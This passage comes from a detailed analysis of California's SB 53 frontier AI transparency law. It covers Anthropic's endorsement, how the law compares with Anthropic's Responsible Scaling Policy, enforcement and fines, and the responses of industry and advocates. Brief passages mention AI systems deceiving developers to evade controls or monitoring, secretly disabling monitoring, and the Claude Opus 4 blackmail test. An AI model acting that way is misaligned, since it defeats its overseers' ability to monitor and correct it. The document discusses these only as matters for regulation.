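SB 53 uses computing power to decide which models it covers. Anthropic called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but saw a risk that some powerful models would fall below it. According to the committee's analysis, the main reason is that more efficient training reduces the computing power needed to build a model that could cause a catastrophe, so a fixed threshold covers less of the danger each year. In a later proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggested a threshold ten times lower, to be followed over time by one based on capabilities.

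Anthropic also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and safeguards. It said that publishing on these subjects had strengthened its own work, whereas the trade groups saw detailed disclosure as a security risk. Of the three reservations, this one most directly affects whether the law can work as Anthropic hoped. Under the final text, large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. If readers learn that a model passed a test but not how hard the test was, they can't tell a strict framework from a lenient one, so publication puts less pressure on careless companies.

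Finally, Anthropic wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed" as the technology changes. The amendments of 5 September had just removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's scope and simplified the disclosures. Two of Anthropic's three complaints therefore concerned parts of the bill that the amendments had weakened.

The announcement did not mention that the bill had lost its independent audits and its whistleblower protection for contractors. Anthropic may have considered audits premature, as the committee partly did when it delayed them until 2030, or it may not have wanted them. Its policy already provided for an outside review of its procedures about once a year, so an audit requirement would also have made an existing practice compulsory.

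In its letter to the committee, Anthropic left out all three reservations and wrote only that "no major piece of legislation like SB 53 is perfect". The omission was likely tactical, because the bill had to pass both houses that week and a list of defects from a supporter would have helped the bill's opponents more than its author.

### What the endorsement was worth

KQED reported on 8 September that Anthropic's backing was a big win for Wiener, who still faced opposition from large business and technology groups, and that it might help persuade Newsom. Silicon Valley lobbyists had made SB 1047 their main target the year before, and Newsom had shown in his veto message that he was worried about holding back innovation. Anthropic, a fast-growing developer that would have to obey the new bill, was now telling him that it could comply, and Amodei said other large companies could do the same.

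Wiener thanked Anthropic in a written statement to KQED, calling it "a courageous and steadfast champion for innovating safely and responsibly". He added that it could be hard to tell where many AI companies would come down on safety, but that this was never true of Anthropic. He gave this praise even though Anthropic had not formally endorsed his previous bill, and Amodei admitted in the same article to having had "mixed feelings" about it.

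Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the committee's analysis named as a supporter. At the hearing on 11 September, its representative spoke for a few seconds to register its support. Dixon later asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. "I can't speak for them," Wiener replied. The endorsement made the other companies' silence more noticeable, but there is little sign that it changed votes. The committee had already passed a stricter version in July without opposition, and the final version passed the Assembly by a wide margin.

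Newsom's signature was less certain, and he had until 12 October to decide. But his administration had negotiated the September amendments with Wiener before Anthropic announced its support, which suggests that he was already leaning towards signing a bill of this kind. The endorsement probably made it easier for him to sign, but Anthropic's part in the earlier discussions may have mattered more. On the day of the signing, Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, told KQED that Anthropic was proud to have worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table" and develop "practical safeguards". He did not say which safeguards the company had helped to write.

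## What the signed law requires, compared with Anthropic's policy

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of California's Business and Professions Code, and its whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

Anthropic had argued that the bill would formalise what the company already did. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, mostly supports this, since it dealt at least partly with all ten matters that the law requires a frontier AI framework to describe. But the law also created duties to the state that were not in the policy, and the policy included promises that the law does not require of any developer.

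### Two tiers of developer

The law's scope depends on several linked definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, although neither stage alone would pass the threshold. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed the threshold by October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

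A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in January 2027. Counting affiliates prevents a parent company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue.

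Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain whistleblowers. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and add risk information to its model reports. It must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and let safety staff raise concerns anonymously.

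The fines apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid a critical safety incident would be breaking the law, but the Act provides no penalty for it. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also describes the penalty as applying to large frontier developers. The whistleblower rules are an exception, because a safety employee of a smaller company can sue over retaliation. Otherwise, the lighter tier for smaller companies, which legislators added in September 2025 as they raised the revenue threshold, depends largely on companies choosing to obey the law.

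### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion; or evading the control of its developer or user. Property damage includes damage to intangible property but not a fall in a company's share price. This threshold for harm is much lower than the one in the first version of Anthropic's policy.

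Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

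Only the fourth kind of incident can happen before anyone is hurt, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. Anthropic's blackmail experiment with Claude Opus 4 would therefore probably not have been a reportable incident. A model secretly disabling its own monitoring during ordinary work inside the company might count as one, if the developer judged that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The developer makes that judgement initially, and another developer could reasonably judge differently.

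### The ten matters in a frontier AI framework

The codified text on Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists ten matters and requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. The table compares these matters with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The ratings measure how fully the policy covered each matter, not whether its safeguards were good enough.

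| What the framework must describe | What version 2.2 contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practices | A list of security standards to follow "where appropriate", such as ISO 42001 and NIST 800-53, but none for testing models | Partial |
| 2. Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Four capability thresholds, with full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | Close |
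| 3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments | ASL-3 safeguards for any model that Anthropic could not show to be well below a threshold | Close |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards, which the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had to review | Close |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | A promise to seek outside experts' input and to consider outside test results "when available" | Partial |
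| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report | A procedure for changing the policy, but no rule on when a modified model needs a new report | Partial |
| 7. Protecting unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders | The ASL-3 security standard, which excluded insiders with access to the weights | Close |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Internal procedures and exercises for stolen weights and severe jailbreaks | Partial |
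| 9. Internal governance to make sure the company follows these processes | A Responsible Scaling Officer, board approval of changes and anonymous reporting of breaches | Close |
| 10. Managing risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight | A written case about models pursuing the wrong goals, due only at the AI R&D-4 threshold | Partial |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Anthropic's method for thresholds was at least as developed as anything the law requires, but it covered fewer dangers. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, which it listed among the abilities that needed more investigation, with tests before or after release and no set safeguards. It also had no threshold for a model evading human control, though its AI R&D thresholds were closely related. The law may not require either threshold, because it requires developers to describe the thresholds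 they use but does not specify one for each kind of catastrophe.

Anthropic's policy would also match the law's security requirement less closely if a court read "internal or external parties" strictly, because the employees Anthropic left out of its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 are the insiders best placed to copy the model weights.

The largest gap concerns models used inside the company. Anthropic's definition of deployment safeguards included its own employees as users, and it planned to rely on access controls and monitoring for them. But in version 2.2 Anthropic said it expected future revisions to address the risk of an AI system subverting its operators' goals. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to that risk now, whether or not a model has reached any threshold.

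Anthropic's policy is weak on outside assessment. In it, Anthropic promised to "solicit input" from experts and said it might also do so before making its final decisions, but it did not promise that an outsider would test a model before release. Anthropic could still have met the law's fifth requirement by copying this language into a frontier AI framework, because the law requires only a description of how the developer uses third parties.

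### System cards and transparency reports

The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer can put this information in a system card instead. Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 to publish model cards and summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards. Its system cards may have contained more than the policy required, but the table compares only what it had committed to publish.

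| What the report must contain | What version 2.2 committed Anthropic to publish | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | A model card that described them | Close |
| General restrictions on use | A usage policy that banned the most harmful uses | Close |
| The developer's website and a way to contact it | Channels for reporting harmful outputs | Partial |
| Release date, languages and types of output | Nothing specific | Absent |
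| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results (large developers only) | Summaries of the reports on capabilities and safeguards | Close |
| How far third-party evaluators were involved (large developers only) | Nothing specific | Absent |
| Other steps taken to follow the framework (large developers only) | Periodic information about breaches and difficulties in carrying out the policy | Partial |

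The missing release date and languages are trivial. The missing information about evaluators matters more, because readers often have no other way to learn whether anyone outside the company has checked a result. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, but a large developer that has had none must now disclose that.

The law and the policy also treated limited releases differently. Under its policy, if Anthropic deployed a model only to a limited group and not publicly, it expected to share its test results with a US government body instead of the public. Under SB 53, giving a frontier model to any third party for use counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that offers a frontier model to only a few customers must therefore still publish a report.

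Both SB 53 and Anthropic's policy allow a developer to withhold sensitive details. SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which would help the Attorney General in a later case, for instance if an accident showed that a developer had removed a warning and called it a trade secret. Anthropic had made no comparable public promise about its own redactions.

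### Where the law goes further

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it must still report to OES within the 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents, though OES may choose whether to review their reports. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed Anthropic to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, but it set no deadline and did not require reporting accidents to anyone outside the company.

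Large developers must also send OES the confidential summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify in writing. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, OES will give the Legislature and governor an annual report on incidents that does not identify the companies.

A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This ban applies to more than the required documents, with no exception for interviews or blog posts. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities should not break the law.

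SB 53's whistleblower rules add to Anthropic's promises of anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The law requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who used it and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors. It also protects safety staff who go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger. In a retaliation case, an employee has to show only that the report was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for other reasons, a burden that an internal policy can't impose in court.

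Finally, the law adds fines of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that people harmed by a model can't sue under the Act, which leaves enforcement to an office with hundreds of other priorities. This does limit enforcement, although the Act doesn't take away any right to sue that victims have under other laws.

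### Where Anthropic's policy went further

Anthropic had specified in some detail what would make a model dangerous. To decide whether a model had reached CBRN-3, for example, it would compare what people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It would assume these people had funding, up to a year and basic scientific training, but no specialist expertise. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds but does not set them.

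The policy was also specific about safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic had to show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from a generally available model. For ASL-3 security, it expected that roughly 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security. The law contains no comparable test or number.

Anthropic also promised not to release a model without the safeguards it needed, and to withdraw a model or pause training if it could not protect the model. The law includes no such rule. Stanford Law School points out that a developer may release a model that fails its own safety tests unless it has promised not to in its framework, which the law requires it to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by an advocacy group,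 similarly objects that if a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, the Act itself does not require the company to reduce that risk.

The law and Anthropic's policy also differ in timing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, focuses on release. The framework must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, but developers can decide in it what must happen before training. Anthropic's promise to pause also applied to training.

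Anthropic's policy was also broader than the law. It applied to all of Anthropic's models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and it treated a dramatic speed-up in AI research as a separate danger, which the law does not. Anthropic had also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop candidates, employees or former employees from raising safety concerns. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only current safety staff.

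### How a company's own text becomes enforceable

Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce these extra promises. SB 53 addresses that weakness. As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, a company chooses its own standards and methods, and the law then holds the company to them.

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue promises in its framework not to release any model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have spent two weeks trying and failing to get past its safeguards. Its next model crosses that threshold. The testers aren't free until the following month and a rival is about to launch, so the company releases the model without the test.

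A developer that violates its own voluntary policy has broken its word, but it probably hasn't broken the law unless it misled customers or investors in a way that other laws forbid. The company's own officers decide whether there was a breach and what to do about it. They might publish an apology, or people outside the company might never find out.

If the same text is the developer's frontier AI framework under SB 53, the developer breaks the law by releasing the model without the promised test. The Attorney General has to show only that the test did not happen, not that anyone was hurt. If the developer also wrote in its system card that it had followed its framework, it has probably committed a second violation by making a false statement. A safety employee can report the violation to the Attorney General with legal protection, which matters because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation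 points out, the state has no systematic way to check compliance. The maximum fine for two violations is $2 million. The Act provides only for fines and does not expressly let the Attorney General have the model withdrawn, as SB 1047 would have done by allowing court orders, so the model could stay on sale during and after the case.

Suppose the developer had written only that it would apply "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk" before release. It releases the same model with a usage policy and some automated monitoring, and argues it considered these appropriate. The Attorney General would have to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate by a standard the company never defined. The case would be weak without evidence such as internal messages showing that executives overruled safety staff who had called outside testing essential. The developer would still have to publish a summary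 of its risk assessment and the results. Readers might learn from it that the model could help a novice and that no outsider had tested its safeguards, though the release was probably lawful.

If Anthropic had adopted version 2.2 unchanged as its legal framework, much of it would have been closer to the first kind of promise than the second. A court could check whether Anthropic had kept a commitment to replace a model that lacked adequate safeguards. A commitment to use interim measures with "the same level of assurance" as ASL-3 leaves more room for argument, and statements about what Anthropic expected or aimed to do would probably not bind it. If the wording was ambiguous, a court might give some weight to how the Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive read it, but it would be strange for the law to let a company decide whether it had complied.

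It is also unclear how to count violations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned in December 2025 that what counts as a violation of a framework "remains legally unclear". The developer in the example might have committed one violation by releasing the model, or a new one each day that the model remained available without the test. With a limit of $1 million per violation, the maximum penalty could differ by a factor of hundreds. The first disputes under the law, in 2026, also depended on wording.

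### Changing the framework

A developer must publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but it can still drop a promise. The law doesn't define "material" or require the justification to be good.

Under this rule, the developer in the example could delete the promise of outside testing on 28 February, release the model on 1 March and publish the new framework, with its reasons, as late as 30 March. For most of March the public would be reading a promise the company had already dropped. The Attorney General could argue that a change has no effect until the company publishes it, since the law requires developers to publish the framework they follow, but the statute does not clearly settle the point. Version 2.2 was stricter, because Anthropic had promised to update the public text before any change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog.

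Even a prompt justification may not tell readers much about what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu also checked what someone would learn from reading only the explanations that came with some revisions. For 64% of material changes, the reader would not learn exactly what had changed, and for 30% they would see no sign of the change. The explanations failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

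These percentages are approximate. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disagreements. No other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in general terms, though a different set of models still found that most changes weakened commitments. The study covers voluntary frameworks, which are not always the documents that companies use to comply with SB 53, so it doesn't directly test the 30-day rule. It does show that a company can explain a revision at length without telling readers which commitments were lost. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since the people who rewrote the text would know what they had changed.

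### The size of the fine and the incentive to promise little

The maximum fine equals 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 and a half hours' worth, for a company that only just qualifies as large. For Anthropic, at its October 2025 rate, it equaled about 75 minutes of revenue. If releasing a model a month early is worth $10 million to a developer, a single fine won't persuade it to wait, even if it is certain to be caught.

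The law also gives companies a reason to write weaker frameworks. A precise promise carries more risk of a fine and a court case than a vague one, and leaving a promise out is safest. A short framework with weak protocols and plenty of discretion would probably comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further, arguing that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from writing, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. This is probably an exaggeration, because the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a company with no protocols would struggle to claim it had published one. Courts must also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

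Vague frameworks were common before SB 53, so the law is not their only cause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's was the highest, at 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, at 8%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so firmer commitments were feasible, though SB 53 now makes them riskier for the companies that write them.

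One reply to this worry is that a company must disclose its risks whatever it promises. In the discussion under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the law, one commenter argued that the ban on false statements would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another participant, tlevin, replied that companies can't stay silent because the law also requires them to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The commenter answered that this doesn't help with podcasts and blog posts, where companies have no duty to speak. Both points are right, but the required documents matter more because they must cover each new frontier model. However, a large developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so if the framework requires few assessments, there may be little to summarise.

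European rules already call for a substantial framework, but they don't require developers to publish all of it. METR (2026) explains that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must describe to the European AI Office how they assess risks and decide whether those risks are acceptable. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to manage the risks. Most frontier developers except Meta had signed the code by the time SB 53 was before the Legislature, according to Transformer. A signatory can therefore give the regulator in Brussels a detailed document and publish a thinner one in California.

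The stronger argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best. That is a good reason to let companies revise their commitments, as the law does, but it doesn't justify letting them make hardly any.

The low fine also reduces the incentive to be vague. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that it will miss a promised safeguard, the promise adds at most $50,000 to its expected fines, assuming one violation, which is too little to justify rewriting a policy. A company that does weaken its text is more likely to be worried about a public court case, its lawyers' advice or how a future lawsuit might use its broken promises. These concerns grow with the number of specific commitments and depend little on the $1 million limit. Raising the fine alone would make companies more careful to keep their promises, but it would also discourage them from making promises,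 so it would work better alongside a minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

A company can also separate its legal commitments from its voluntary ones, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a compliance framework distinct from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaching the voluntary document is then not a violation in itself, but the ban on false statements still applies because it covers whatever a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could therefore be breaking the law if it ignored its voluntary policy while claiming to follow it, but not if it openly dropped the policy.

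## How rival developers, trade groups and safety advocates responded

SB 53 would also bind Anthropic's largest rivals, but none of them took a formal position on it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear on the lists of supporters and opponents that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compiled for its hearing on 11 September 2025. Trade associations did argue against the bill, and OpenAI and Meta praised it only after Newsom signed it.

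### OpenAI's letter to the governor

OpenAI came closest to taking a side beforehand. On 11 August, while the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53 but asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant" with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to testing its models with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

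Lehane argued that duplicate rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. He warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", a reference to a state law that many property developers blame for delaying construction. He also wrote that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some need sensitive information and national security expertise. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules", with about 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures.

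Lehane was probably right that a federal agency is better placed to test whether a model can help build a weapon. But SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a framework, and doesn't require California to test models. An agreement with CAISI doesn't require developers to publish or follow a framework. The EU code overlaps more with SB 53, but it requires little publication. Most frontier developers had signed it, so under Lehane's proposal nearly every company the bill targeted could have counted as compliant from the first day, and Californians would have lost the public documents.

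Newsom and the legislature gave OpenAI only a small part of what it wanted. The final text lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if they are at least as strict. A company's agreement with an agency wouldn't qualify. OpenAI still told reporters after the signing that it was pleased with the law's "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Fortune (2025).

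Lehane went further in a LinkedIn post, writing that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. A Politico headline gives this claim some support, referring to "apparent input from OpenAI" and others in the September amendments. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The only industry participants he named were Anthropic, which gave "technical assistance", and the trade group TechNet.

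### The subpoena to Encode

Lehane's post helped provoke a public quarrel. On 10 October, Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the bill's supporters. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that a sheriff's deputy had come to Calvin's home in August, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Encode received one as well. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk over its nonprofit mission and governance. Encode had filed a brief in that case supporting some of Musk's arguments.

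Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step and said the law firm had phoned Calvin in advance to arrange a time. On the bill, he wrote: "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards."

Kwon also published the subpoena's nine requests, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, a commentary hostile to the company. Several concerned Musk, but the seventh was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involving Musk. When critics pointed to the word "all", Kwon answered that this was standard language and that lawyers on each side then negotiate to narrow the request.

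Other requests already covered Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk, so the seventh mainly added material about a bill that had no obvious bearing on the lawsuit. This supports Calvin's complaint that OpenAI was seeking the private communications of people campaigning for SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. It doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten them, since lawyers often begin with broad demands. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits, all critical of OpenAI, that had received subpoenas. One was the Midas Project, which had also registered its support for SB 53. Its subpoena concerned OpenAI's corporate restructuring and did not mention the bill, so the restructuring was probably OpenAI's main concern.

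Encode, which had three full-time employees, refused to hand over any documents and told OpenAI that it had no funding from Musk. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, but there is no sign that it weakened the group's campaign. He told Goldman that he had waited to speak publicly until Newsom signed the bill because he didn't want the story to be about Encode and OpenAI fighting.

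Critics included OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, who wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were "so many ways to engage productively" on a bill like SB 53. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but objected to "dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

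Meta launched a super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections, to resist AI regulation in general, according to San Francisco Public Press. After the signing, a Meta spokesperson called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Google took no public position, and neither Microsoft nor xAI registered one with the committee.

Journalists disagreed about whether Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. Government Technology counted them among its "largest and most vocal opponents", while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited Politico's reporting that neither had opposed it publicly. IAPP's account fits the record better, though Kwon's claim that OpenAI "did not oppose" the bill is generous, since the company had asked for an exemption it would have qualified for. KQED overstated other developers' support when it wrote that they "got behind Wiener's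 effort". Its evidence was a statement that Meta made once the outcome was settled.

The companies had reasons to stay quiet. Anthropic had told legislators that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed similar practices, and a company that opposed the bill would have had to explain why it didn't want to be legally required to follow them. TechNet could ask for amendments without any member making the request under its own name.

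In late 2025, after SB 53 had become law, OpenAI lobbied New York's governor to bring that state's stricter bill into line with it. So did Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI changed its position again in 2026 and asked for a tougher law.

### The trade groups' objections

Five associations opposed the bill outright: the Business Software Association, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four others opposed it unless Wiener amended it: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Insights Association. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments.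 These nine opponents were far fewer than the 165 companies and organisations that had registered against SB 1047.

The Chamber of Progress warned that the bill's "sweeping restrictions" would chill innovation, according to IAPP. That description is hard to reconcile with the bill, which restricts no model and which the committee called "very light-touch". The Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet made a more detailed case in a joint letter, which also acknowledged "meaningful improvements" to the bill.

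They argued first that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. Like the Working Group, they cited DeepSeek as a small company with a potentially risky model. They wrote that the bill covered powerful models only if the developer had $500 million in revenue, but it also placed lighter duties on smaller developers. The DeepSeek example was also weaker than they suggested. The company was known for training models with unusually little computing power, so even without the revenue test, its models would probably have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A law based on risk would need some way to measure a model's capabilities, and it would reach more startups. Lehane, another industry critic of the bill, had asked Newsom for the opposite, an exemption for smaller developers.

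The three groups also wanted Wiener to state that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified. The request was fair, because the law requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and it is unclear whether that includes an openly released model that someone else has retrained to remove the safeguards.

On trade secrets, the groups objected to sending the state a summary of internal risks every three months, saying the summaries were unnecessary and would be a target for criminals and foreign governments. They cited the Working Group's warning about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but that warning was mainly about public disclosure, and the summaries are confidential. The bill also tells the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff who need the information, and the three-month schedule is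 only a default. The groups also thought companies should be able to omit confidential information without justifying each redaction, which would leave readers unable to tell a complete document from a redacted one. Critics on the other side complained that the state has no right to inspect the redacted passages, though it would have had that right under SB 1047.

The groups objected that the whistleblower provisions rewrote "already robust" law for a single industry. They pointed to California's general statute, which protects employees who report illegal conduct, and argued that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a standard for lawful conduct. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps in the general statute, which does not cover contractors or protect employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 fills the second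 gap for some safety staff. Rules for one industry are common, and aviation, motor vehicles and railways each have their own. The groups also weakened their complaint about subjectivity by praising existing federal law for protecting reports of "substantial and specific dangers", nearly the same phrase.

The groups then complained of a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". That is the maximum fine, and only large developers can face it. But the September amendments had removed the smaller maximum fines for lesser violations, so the text no longer guarantees that the fine for a trivial omission will be small. The groups' proposal to focus on material failures would have been a sensible clarification.

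They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could seek a fine. This would do little harm if a published report were missing an item, but it could extend the 15-day deadline for incident reports to 75 days, and a company that had released a model without a promised test could not undo the release. They objected that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, but the bill requires only a short, plain statement, which the developer can amend later.

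Other opponents emphasised the patchwork of state laws. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, the interviewer noted that Andreessen Horowitz had suggested some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unfairly restricting trade between states. Wiener replied that he had no faith in Washington to pass meaningful AI safety rules and that the Trump administration's attempts to block state laws amounted to "rewarding his funders". His reply explains why he wouldn't wait for federal rules but doesn't address the constitutional objection. A better answer is that the doctrine is aimed mainly at laws that favour local businesses, and SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based. The final bill also reduced one kind of patchwork by barring California's cities and counties from passing their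 own rules on frontier models.

David Sacks's charge in October that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture concerned the company's motives more than the content of the law.

### Why advocates backed the bill

The committee listed more than 50 supporters, although Encode appears three times under different names. The supporters included AI safety groups, trade unions, parents' organisations, a few small AI companies and the University of California, which stood to host CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster.

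Many of the bill's supporters valued it mainly for the information companies would have to disclose. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, called it "evidence-generating policy". He said nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so disclosure can help legislators decide what to regulate. In a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk at Berkeley, said that building on companies' voluntary commitments would help to "surface signs of threats in a timely manner". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, thought the law was overdue because AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Darius Emrani, who runs a company that tests AI agents, drew on his experience in the self-driving car industry to argue that transparency had made it safer.

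Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor, cared most about CalCompute. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), it celebrated a law that would "democratize access to the computing power used for artificial intelligence". The law provided no money for this, and the state would set up the CalCompute planning group only if the legislature funded it.

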